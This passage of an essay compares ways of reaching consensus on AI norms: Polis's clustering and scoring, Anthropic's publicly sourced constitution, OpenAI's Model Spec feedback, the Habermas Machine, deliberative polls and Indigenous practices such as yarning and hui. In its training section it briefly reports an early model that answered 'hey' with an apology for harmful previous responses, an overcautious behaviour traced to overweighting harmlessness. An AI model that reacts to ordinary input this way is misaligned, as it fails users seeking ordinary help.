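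Agreement is also squared, so a statement that 80 per cent of people agree with is 64 times as likely to appear as an otherwise similar one that 10 per cent agree with. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that the system prioritises divisive statements because they help to form groups, although this is only part of the formula. A high E gives a divisive statement more exposure, but a statement that almost everybody rejects gets less.

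In Polis, each pass on a statement makes it less likely that the next person will see it. People often pass because a statement is badly worded or irrelevant, but according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the team is still debating whether people also pass on expert statements because of the technical language. In an American conversation, a statement about mana whenua might be shown to fewer people because most voters would not know the term and would pass.

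Early statements collect more votes, and people who take part early don't see later statements unless they come back. In strict mode, moderators must approve each statement before anyone can vote on it. Otherwise statements go out at once, and moderators can remove those they consider abusive or off-topic. Small and colleagues say that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators" and that even light moderation can introduce bias. Wright, in slides for a New Zealand seminar on Polis, says that moderation is difficult and slow, but that without it participants have to get through large numbers of nonsensical or repetitive statements.

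### Why participants cannot reply

Polis participants cannot reply directly to a statement they think is wrong. They can vote against it or write a statement of their own, but Polis shows statements to people in a semi-random order, so the original author may never see theirs.

The developers deliberately left out replies. Small and colleagues argue that reply threads let individuals take a conversation off topic. The *FAQ* adds that people cannot troll others by replying to provoke a further response. The Taiwanese organisers who adopted Polis also wanted to avoid moderating the long, nested discussions of an internet forum. Voting also takes little effort, and in the developers' experience about ten participants vote for every one who writes a statement.

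A talking circle delays replies too, but the others hear the reply when that person's turn comes. In Polis, a reply becomes a separate item from the statement it answers. If someone claims that a community put its ancestor story online itself, and someone else knows that a museum posted it without asking, voters may see the claim and not the correction. Wright makes the related criticism that semi-random presentation lacks narrative.

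The strongest evidence for the rule against replies is that Polis has worked at a scale where ordinary discussion would be very hard to follow. The *FAQ* reports a German conversation in which more than 33,000 participants cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements. It does not compare Polis with a similar conversation that allowed replies, so it doesn't show how much the ban contributed or what participants lost by it.

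### What has changed since 2021

The method has changed less than the software around it. *Clustering Algorithms*, another page from the Computational Democracy Project, still names K-means as the main method for finding groups. *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, a set of documents in the Polis code repository, treats the older program, written in Clojure, as the correct version. That program still fills missing votes with column means, finds at most five groups, and changes the number of groups only after a new number has scored best four times. For conversations with more than 10,000 participants or 5,000 statements, it uses a faster version of the principal components step.

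The developers are rewriting the program in Python. An AI agent translated much of the code, and the new version's results do not yet quite match the old one's. It lacks the four-wins rule, for example. The 2021 paper remains a good guide to the basic calculation, but organisers who run different versions on the same votes could get different groups.

Polis may soon change more visibly. Colin Megill, one of the developers, spoke about the project in June 2025 at a conference of the British civic technology charity mySociety, which lists a "sneak preview" of Polis 2.0 beside the session. Wright's slides mention fees for new AI features. The original algorithm groups people using only their votes and does not analyse language, so the same votes would produce the same groups if every statement were in Māori or were a picture.

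### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 to write a constitution for an AI model, and published a paper about it the next year. In it, Huang and colleagues say they believe theirs was the first language model trained on principles from the public. Their account is unusually useful because they recorded the decisions they made, including some they regretted.

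The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The team could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. To find people who knew something about generative AI, the team used two multiple-choice questions about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and news they had read in the past four months. According to Anthropic's post, the team invited those who chose generative AI or ChatGPT both times.

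The team added this filter after pilots in which confused participants submitted irrelevant or incoherent statements. Huang and colleagues thought it would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a lower bar than having read about it and discussed it at home, so the sample is better described as Americans who had already taken an interest in AI. The filter would have excluded someone who had never talked about chatbots, even if a chatbot had retold their community's stories.

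Participants saw the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and 21 seed statements. The organisers had taken seven of these from Anthropic's existing constitution and tried to make the set diverse. It included a statement that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and another that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. The organisers also changed Polis so that people had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before they could add one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, and it meant that people read many other suggestions before adding their own.

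The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. Both accounts give the average as 34 votes per person, which may be a mistake, since 34 is the average number of votes per statement. On either figure, the average person voted on about 3 per cent of the statements.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria that the two organisations had agreed in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, or rewrote them where possible. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained. The average person voted on at most 14 per cent of these. The standard method would have filled the rest of that person's row in the table with averages of other people's votes.

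The organisers removed some statements because of how the model was trained. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity and another wanted it to keep up with current events, but a new constitution cannot give a model those abilities. The organisers might also have removed "The AI should ask a community before it retells its stories", since a chatbot had no obvious way to ask. Participants could propose rules for what the model said, but they had little influence over what the company built around it.

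Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues reproduce a chart with 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, which shows the data before cleaning, according to Anthropic's post. Most statements were not very divisive. Huang and colleagues measured this with a polarisation index that runs from 0, when all votes go one way, to 1, when agree and disagree votes balance exactly. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 per cent if nobody passes. The groups did differ over whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare.

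### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The median statement had a group-aware consensus score of 0.70. The algorithm could not determine what score a statement needed to be included, so the organisers matched the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

Huang and colleagues roughly matched the length and density of the public constitution to the one Anthropic's employees had written because they knew Anthropic's training method worked with a document like that, so a similar one was less likely to fail. This also made the two constitutions easier to compare. But if Anthropic's employees had written a shorter document, fewer of the public's ideas would have been included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point, and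 list alternatives, such as keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training.

With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85 per cent support in each if they agree equally, and neither can fall below about 72 per cent. A bare majority would therefore not have been enough. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule because principles that most participants chose would govern the model, which is a fair description of who prevailed. "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister" were excluded because they lacked general support, and the statements about liberty and the common good because they lacked support across the groups.

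Because the remaining statements overlapped, three people independently removed duplicates and merged similar ideas, then agreed on how to resolve their differences. They combined three statements into one principle: "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", one against encouraging racism, and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. The organisers did not want an idea to count for more just because several people had proposed it without seeing one another's versions. But Anthropic acknowledges in its post that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

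Finally, they reworded the statements for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." According to Anthropic (2023), the finished constitution had 75 principles and the company's own had 58. About half the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

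If the ancestor statement had passed, it might have become "Choose the response that least retells a community's ancestor stories without its permission." The model would also have had a principle favoring balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. Participants voted on each statement separately and never said which should take priority when two conflicted. Disagreement about such trade-offs is one of the main reasons for consulting the public, but Huang and colleagues left them to the model. They say that future work will need much more human input on them.

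### Training and results

The team trained two models about the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time, one with the public constitution and the other with Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

Each model learned to produce responses that a grader model preferred under its constitution. An early version followed these preferences too closely and answered "hey" with an apology for its harmful previous responses. The team traced the problem to giving harmlessness too much weight and reduced that weight. They also used the same prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. For example, a rule about ancestor stories will have little effect on a model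 if no training prompt mentions one.

The public constitution did not make the model less capable. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and understanding, the public model scored 72.3 per cent and the other model 72.4 per cent. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful.

The harmlessness results are harder to interpret. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and the team converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The public model scored 0 and the other 22. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. The paper's table also labels the measure "harmfulness",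 but its text calls it harmlessness. The results are therefore not good evidence that the public's rules made the model either safer or less safe.

The two models differed more clearly on bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories, with large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by retraining the model without the accessibility principles.

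The team also compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans of different political views. The public model's answers resembled those of every political group less, by two to three percentage points, even though its rules came from a broad sample of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the participants' principles about impartiality.

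The public model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers designed their prompts to bring out such differences, so this example does not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its 75 principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing such constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. It also cites earlier work in which specific principles steered fine details of behaviour better than general ones did. This gives some reason to prefer a precise rule about ancestor stories to a general instruction to be respectful, but it is not evidence that a model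 would follow the precise rule.

### Surveys and OpenAI's rules

In an ordinary survey, the organiser writes all the questions, and respondents cannot point out that an important one is missing, except perhaps in a comment box. Small and colleagues contrast this with a "wiki survey", in which participants supply many of the items, and say Polis is meant to give participants more power to set the agenda. Organisers keep some of that power because they still write the prompt and control moderation. But in the American exercise, participants introduced ideas that Anthropic's constitution lacked, such as adapting to people with disabilities.

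A survey can ask every respondent the same questions, so researchers don't have to estimate missing votes or account for when each person joined. It can also ask about a specific AI response instead of a general principle. This helps because someone may agree that an AI should "respect cultural knowledge" without knowing what that would mean when a user asks for a story.

OpenAI asked people to judge concrete examples. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For the exercise it published that August, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about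 the best response. Each prompt had four responses, three written to represent different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

The people who ranked the responses did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that ranked the same responses according to the Spec, for comparison. People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

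The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, not approval of the document. OpenAI admits that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, that a different model might rank the responses differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker. That training could have made the ranker agree with the public for reasons that had little to do with the Spec. The figure also covers only the situations OpenAI's researchers thought of, because OpenAI chose the prompts. If no prompt involved an ancestor story, a Māori respondent could not have added one.

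OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would narrow the largest gaps. In one, an AI model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether the ranker then agreed more often with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a person could not read everything if many more people took part. OpenAI also worried that a highly automated process might not seem legitimate, because people would find it harder to understand.

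OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. Proposals to alter rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. In OpenAI's example of political persuasion, a participant might find one persuasive message acceptable, but the company also had to consider the effect of someone using its model to send tailored messages to millions of people. This is a reasonable objection to treating the rankings as instructions, but it also means that the company decided when public opinion had missed something important.

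OpenAI adopted some changes and said they would appear in the next release of the Spec. LLMBase, an AI news site, reported that the changes concerned political content, one of the areas where OpenAI had found disagreement. OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which reworded the Spec to match what participants wanted where its principles already allowed that, and changes to the principles themselves. It wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

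Unlike Barlo with his Elders, OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it lists this as a limitation of the work.

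## What each method means by consensus

In Polis, a statement can score high enough to count as consensus when about 85 per cent of each opinion group votes for it, even if none of the voters have met each other. At the media trust that Stephens studied, the members settled on a chair who had argued against his own appointment. The two results have little in common, though both could naturally be called consensus.

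### Four meanings of the word

Suppose people are considering whether an AI assistant may retell a community's ancestor story, and someone proposes a rule against doing so without the community's permission.

Shared opinion exists when people privately think alike. Forty relatives might each believe that an AI assistant should ask first, without ever having told one another. A survey can detect shared opinion, but the opinion doesn't commit anyone, so half of the relatives could change their minds next month without breaking a promise. If each wrongly thought that the others disagreed, all forty might keep quiet at a meeting.

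Polis's consensus score measures cross-group agreement, which exists when most people in every group support a statement, although the groups differ on much else. The score stops a large group from outvoting a small one, provided that the software has recognised the small one as a group. If 450 people in each of two 500-person opinion groups vote for the rule, the score is about 0.81, above the 0.723 cut-off for the public constitution. The score would still be about 0.81 if the story belonged to a community of 12 who want it told widely, and all 12 were among the 100 people who voted "disagree".

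Consent means accepting a decision one would not have chosen. A grandmother might want an AI assistant to tell a family story because her grandchildren in the city may never hear it otherwise, while her cousins fear the assistant will garble it. After a long talk she still thinks they are wrong, but she agrees that the assistant should send people to the family instead. She would have voted against that rule on Polis, but a meeting based on consent would count her as part of the consensus, as long as she had been free to refuse.

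People make a joint commitment when they bind themselves as a group to do something. The relatives might promise to take the story off their website, choose an aunt to answer requests, and back her when she turns one down. Each could then reproach a cousin who quietly sent the story to a developer. The grandmother can join the commitment without changing her opinion. Combining people's separate answers cannot create such a commitment, although people may vote to confirm one.

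Surveys measure shared opinion, and Polis identifies agreement across groups. In the talking circles at Kahnawake, participants worked towards statements that everyone felt able to agree with, which could mean shared opinion or consent, depending on what each person meant by "able". A hui can produce both consent and joint commitment. SK consented when he accepted the chair, and for Smith and colleagues, consensus includes a duty to uphold what the hui has decided. Yarning need not end in any of these, since Barlo's Elders did not have to agree with one another. A numerical threshold does not settle the meaning of consensus either, because if an assembly required 80 per cent approval, its members could still approve a proposal because they liked it or only because they could accept it.

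### Connor's case against the label

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, criticises Polis's use of the word "consensus". She argues that people achieve consensus by interacting, whereas Polis finds a pattern in votes on separate statements. She concludes that the label is misleading and that the software produces "illusions of consensus".

A civic association in a small city near Amsterdam tried Polis once. The software reported consensus, but the association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw "no substantive connections between the statements" and doubted that the word applied. He believed consensus required people to talk in person. The association stopped using Polis, partly because of concerns about giving data to an American company, and began building an alternative.

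Polis finds patterns in votes on separate statements. Small and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method assumes no relationship between statements, except that people can compare them. De la Rive Box therefore saw the software's normal behaviour. A conversation about the ancestor story might show wide support for "Elders deserve respect", "The AI should say where it found a story" and "The AI should be easy to use". Everyone could agree with all three and still have no rule about retelling the story.

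The claim that consensus requires interaction is easier to dispute. Connor draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who described public opinion as emerging from discussion in places such as salons and coffeehouses, though she also cites critics who point out how many people were excluded. She adds research in linguistic anthropology on how people form opinions in relation to one another. But *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives the common definition of consensus as agreement by a large fraction of a social group, which does not specify how the group came to agree. Anyone who uses that definition can accept everything Connor reports about Polis and still reject her conclusion.

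De la Rive Box complains about unconnected statements and believes in talking face to face, but these are separate issues. A long meeting can still end with a list of unrelated points, and a carefully designed survey can produce a coherent set of rules.

Connor has limited evidence on whether the label actually misleads people. She analysed public interviews, talks and papers, mainly by Polis's founders Christopher Small and Colin Megill, along with media coverage and published data from Polis conversations. Nobody from the Computational Democracy Project replied to her. Her material does show how the founders talk. In 2016 Megill said that leaving out replies "gets you a matrix", which machines analyse well. In 2022 he told an audience at Bard College that clicking takes much less effort than writing, so everybody can take part. In a 2018 talk to programmers, Small described gathering and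 reconciling people's views as a "signal problem", and suggested that common ground appears once political manoeuvring is removed.

This supports her view that the founders think of consensus as something that already exists and can be found, but it does not show that participants or officials believed the voters had reached an agreement together. The one organiser she cites did not believe they had, and she found no other public criticism like his.

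Connor has a stronger case against using language models to write consensus statements. The Polis team gave Anthropic's Claude data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked it for new statements likely to win consensus. One was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents had agreed on more pointed statements, voting 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 606 to 25 that they wanted more choice of internet service. Connor argues that Claude's statements smooth over these conflicts and leave the council with little to act on. The team never put Claude's statements to residents, so nobody knows how they would have voted. But her comparison also counts in favour of ordinary Polis, because residents voting on separate statements had raised a possible conflict of interest in their local government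 and agreed on how officials should handle it.

### What happens after the map

The 2021 paper on Polis by Small and colleagues partly answers Connor. It describes the output as a map "to be fed to subsequent processes". vTaiwan, a public consultation process, used Polis to discuss the regulation of Uber, then held face-to-face dialogue, and legislation came later. Nearly 2,000 people joined the Uber conversation, and 1,238 remained in the analysis. They split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. A later meeting could start from insurance instead of repeating the argument over whether Uber was a good thing. Used this way, Polis supplies an agenda, and the interaction Connor asks for comes afterwards.

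This answers her only where such a meeting takes place. In the 2023 American exercise, participants never met to discuss the results. Even in Taiwan, far fewer people could take part in a meeting than had voted online, and those who attended could not consent on behalf of the rest. Small and colleagues also claim that the software does more than map opinions, writing that its methods can help "build consensus in a policy-making setting". Organisers could avoid much of the difficulty by reporting that a statement had majority support in every opinion group, which is what the votes show.

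Another limit is that agreement in the Uber votes depended heavily on wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. On the ancestor story, people might support "Communities should control their own stories" but split over "The AI should refuse to tell a story that is already public". Polis would score each statement separately. People in a meeting would probably notice that both concern the same story, and would have to work out which mattered more.

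### Agreeing on what to do

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu based his account of consensus more on consent than on shared opinion. In *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics*, he argued that African deliberation often proceeded by consensus as a matter of principle, though he advised some caution about so broad a generalisation. He saw the search for consensus as a deliberate effort to go beyond majority decision. Because he was writing about African politics, his work can clarify the idea of consensus but does not describe yarning, talking circles or hui.

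Wiredu's *Democracy by Consensus* uses the trial of Socrates to illustrate what is wrong with majority rule. An Athenian court of about 500 citizens found him guilty by roughly 280 votes to 220. Wiredu argued that if the city's popular assembly usually divided along those lines, a substantial share of citizens would have no effective say in decisions, even though they could all attend and vote.

People who seek consensus in Wiredu's sense may agree on an action while still disagreeing about the moral question behind it. One cousin may believe that an ancestor is present whenever someone tells the story, while another considers it a good tale for children. They are unlikely to settle that, but they can agree that the assistant should refer people to the family. Polis can record support for the same compromise if somebody writes it as a statement, but an "agree" vote doesn't show whether the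 person believes in the rule or is making a concession to the others.

The philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze replied to Wiredu's account, and Matolino's *A Response to Eze's critique of Wiredu's consensual democracy* identifies three objections in that reply. Much of the disagreement concerns what made consensus work. According to *Rationality and Consensus in Kwasi Wiredu's Traditional African Polities*, if Wiredu is right, people reached consensus by reasoning and could do so in a modern society, but if Eze is right, consensus depended on traditional supports that have largely disappeared from urban Africa and would not work there now. Matolino defends Wiredu and thinks consensual democracy has more appeal than Eze allows. A similar doubt applies to any organisation that copies a consensus-based meeting. It can seat people in a circle and let them talk until they agree, but it may lack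 whatever made the original participants feel bound by the result.

Appeals to a shared interest can also hide power. A leader who claims that everyone in a community wants the same thing makes any objector look confused or disloyal. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia seem to have drawn on a view of precolonial consensus similar to Wiredu's, and both went on to lead one-party states. On a smaller scale, a prominent family might tell an AI company that "we all want our stories protected". Even if that is true, it doesn't settle which family gives permission or who gets any payment. The record of a meeting may look the same whether people consented freely or gave in to pressure.

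### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, falls somewhere between a vote and a meeting. It drafts statements that a group might endorse, using what each member has written privately. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

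The groups usually had five members. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turned the opinions into candidate group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and select statements to show the group. The members then ranked the statements themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements, the members ranked those too, and each person chose between the winning original and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

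To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write group statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. This comparison also had no round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

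The round of criticism improved the drafts. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it because they had put more work into it, so the team ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the criticisms. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and the weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first drafts to 0.36 in the revisions.

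Bakker and colleagues had found something similar with a forerunner of the system. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of a draft, those members were more likely to disagree with it. The drafts were evidently not so bland that anyone would have accepted them. This partly answers Connor's worry about generic consensus, at least for small groups.

People's opinions also moved closer together. Groups were less evenly divided after the sessions, with the gap between the percentages on each side of a question widening by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's written opinions, and their groups showed no such change. The paper's summary calls this a direct exchange of views, but these participants did not hold a conversation, so the result does not show that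 the machine brings people closer together than talking would.

Endorsing a statement differs slightly from all four kinds of consensus. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they do not fully share its view, and call this a form of "settled disagreement". For example, five relatives might all endorse a statement saying that most of them want the assistant to ask permission, while some would let it tell any published story. They would agree on what the group thinks but would not yet have consented to a rule, so a company reading the statement would still have to decide what its assistant should do.

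The researchers did not test groups of more than five, people outside the United Kingdom, or decisions that participants would have to carry out. They reproduced the main results with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, but without the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies usually hear. The system also cannot check facts, so if one relative mistakenly wrote that the community had put the story online itself, the draft could repeat the mistake.

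Participants never spoke to one another either. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, acknowledges that this leaves little room for trust, empathy and reciprocity. The essay calls it an open question whether people need these to write a good proposal or to keep accepting it afterwards. It also warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements.

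### How discussion changes opinions

Discussion does not always move people toward agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two online deliberative polls held in collaboration with Meta. The 2022 poll covered online safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Control groups answered the same surveys before and after, but did not deliberate.

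The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changed who agreed with whom. For example, one person may start out keener than another to let chatbots tell traditional stories. After deliberation, that person may still be keener, or the order may have reversed. Kendall's tau is the share of all such pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse as keep it.

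In the poll on AI, the median tau across questions was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for the control group. This means about 66 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69 per cent without it. The difference is small, but it appeared on 41 of 44 questions in 2023 and 69 of 71 in 2022. Roughly three pairs in ten changed order in the control group, where people answered the same questions twice without deliberating, so a single survey may make opinions look more settled than they are.

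Deliberation also affected how far apart people's answers were. In the control groups, the spread of answers narrowed slightly on nearly every question. Among those who deliberated, it widened on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, but on only 4 of 44 in the AI poll. Discussion can evidently widen a disagreement as well as reduce one, though these results also reflect the briefings and expert sessions.

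To study what might change minds, Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4 models to code 6,232 remarks from discussions at a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. When more of the remarks favoured a proposal, the group's average opinion moved further towards it, even among people who had not spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points well, while new ideas made no detectable difference. The study had no control group, and the briefings may have persuaded people before they spoke, so the researchers do not claim that the remarks caused the change.

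They interpret the result as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. But the model scored whether a remark included "examples or anecdotes", so the finding may have as much to do with stories as with logic. That makes it relevant to yarning, although 45-second turns in an online meeting are very different from a yarn.

Deliberation helped some people form an opinion. In the AI poll, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants but barely changed in the control group. Someone who has never thought about who may tell an ancestor story might need to talk about it before she has an opinion that a survey can measure.

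## What happens to people who disagree

Some people form an opinion and then find that most of the others reject it. Suppose a woman objects to the proposed AI norm "An AI assistant may retell any story that someone has published." A museum once put her family's ancestor story online without asking, and she knows other families with the same complaint.

### Thirty votes in a thousand

In an invented Polis conversation, 1,000 people vote on that norm, and the software sorts them into two opinion groups. Group A has 600 members, of whom 540 agree. Group B has 400, of whom 360 agree. Thirty of the voters are Indigenous, including the woman. All thirty vote "disagree", and all thirty are in group B. Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' estimated agreement, so the norm scores

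541/602 × 361/402 = about 0.81

That score is well above 0.723, the cut-off for the 2023 public constitution. An organiser would see about 90 per cent support in both groups. Three-quarters of the people in group B who did not agree were Indigenous, but the score does not show this.

Now suppose the software had put the thirty in a group of their own. Nobody changes a vote. Group B shrinks to 370 members, of whom 360 agree, and the new group has 30 votes and no agreement:

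541/602 × 361/372 × 1/32 = about 0.03

The lowest score in the 2023 exercise was 0.04. Small and colleagues say their score helps to "respect minority dissent", and in the second calculation it gives 3 per cent of the voters something close to a veto. If the cut-off stayed at 0.723 and the other votes did not change, 26 of the thirty would have to agree before the norm could pass. Five holdouts could stop it. With only two groups, it would take 78 people in group B to do the same. (A cut-off chosen for two groups is harsher with three, so organisers might lower it, but hardly as far as 0.03.)

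The thirty get this protection only if they form a cluster, which depends on how they vote on the other statements. In a conversation about AI, most of those might concern honesty, privacy or political balance. If the thirty vote on them much as the rest of group B does, one shared objection will barely move them on the map, because the map reflects the largest differences in voting. On Polis's scale of +1 and −1, a statement that splits 1,000 people evenly has a variance of 1, while one that only the thirty reject has a variance of about 0.12. The software also makes no more than five groups, so larger divisions may leave a small minority without a group of its own.

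Missing votes make this harder. If everyone who did not agree with the norm voted against it, its average vote is 0.8, so the software would place an Indigenous participant who never saw the norm as though she had voted 0.8 in favour.

The thirty would be more likely to form a group if the conversation also included statements about sacred places, images of the dead and who owns recordings of a language, and if they voted alike on those. So their protection depends partly on which subjects the organisers and other participants raise, and partly on whether the thirty agree with one another about them. Thirty people from different nations might share this objection and little else, and Polis would then be unlikely to group them.

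The woman can write her own statement, such as "The AI should ask the family first." This may be her best chance, since people who had not thought about permission might agree with it. But if only the thirty support it, Polis will soon show it to few other people. Under Polis's priority formula, a statement with 3 per cent support is 900 times less likely to appear than one with 90 per cent, other things being equal. Even if the thirty form a group of their own, Polis's description of that group might leave out their objection, because the software first looks for statements that members are unusually likely to agree with and uses the ones they reject only if it finds none.

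A simple majority vote would do worse, because the norm has 90 per cent support however anyone groups the voters. Polis at least protects some minorities. It also keeps every vote, so a researcher who knew what to look for could find the thirty later.

### What the public constitution left out

Americans who took part in the 2023 exercise also disagreed on some statements, and Huang and colleagues give examples of those that failed. Two rival statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty, lacked consensus across the opinion groups. Four more had too little support overall. One was about giving advice and another about being an ordained minister. The other two said that AI should have emotion and that developers should not train it with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

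Neither side in the dispute over whether liberty or the common good should come first got its way. The finished constitution has one instruction for the model to choose the response that most encourages the common good and another to choose the one that most respects human autonomy, so both sides could find something they valued in it. This seems a fair way to treat two large camps, though someone who read only the constitution would not learn that they had disagreed.

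Both opinion groups in this exercise had hundreds of members, so there was no small group for the score to protect. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group. They identified participants only by random numbers, wanted to protect their privacy, and did not want to claim that the results represented any particular community. They acknowledge that such an analysis might have helped to represent marginalised people. The published results therefore don't show whether Native American participants were outvoted on anything.

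A norm can count as less divisive than most on Huang and colleagues' polarisation index even if every Indigenous participant rejects it. The invented norm about published stories would score 0.20 if everyone who did not agree voted against it, while the median statement in 2023 scored 0.25. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low polarisation they report reduces the risk that subgroups will reject the principles because they feel unrepresented, but a low score does not rule out such a rejection.

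In its own constitution, Anthropic handled one kind of minority differently. Four of the 58 principles favor the response least likely to harm or offend people outside the rich West, including those from a "non-western cultural tradition of any sort". Those people did not have to win a vote or form a cluster to be considered, but they depended on Anthropic's employees to think of them and guess correctly what would offend them.

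### An objection in a circle

In a yarn, the woman could object without voting, by telling the others how her aunt came across the story on the museum's website and what the museum said when the family complained. Somebody else might then describe a recording that a library had saved from being lost. Participants don't have to agree, so neither story has to be rejected. But a listener may mistake an objection told as a story for a digression and cut it off, as Bessarab and Ng'andu did with some of their participants' stories. Under Barlo and colleagues' protocol, the woman would see the analysis afterwards and could say if the researcher had missed her point.

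In a talking circle, nobody could answer her until she had passed the object on. If the circle was looking for statements everyone felt able to agree with, as the circles at Kahnawake did, her objection could keep the norm out or change it. The group might end up with "An AI assistant may retell a story if the family agreed to its publication." This is more than a "disagree" vote could achieve, but the final statement might not show that anyone had objected to an earlier one.

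A hui gives people more room to argue. The scholar Poia Rewi, quoted by Smith and colleagues, calls formal speechmaking, or whaikōrero, "a safe and stylised means of airing differences and resolving conflict". A good speaker listens for a point someone else has made, develops it, and then supports or criticises it. The opening practices include leaving Tūmatauenga, the god of war, at the door. Janet Holmes, a linguist whose work Stephens draws on, found that people in Māori workplace meetings tended to direct criticism at the group rather than at one person, who might feel ashamed. In the same way, the woman could say "we have been careless with our stories" in front of the cousin who gave this one to the museum.

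At the media trust, the others answered SK's objection without accepting it. He remained chair, but because of his objection the trust also elected a deputy to run the meetings he could not attend. Polis has no step where people change a proposal to address one person's objection.

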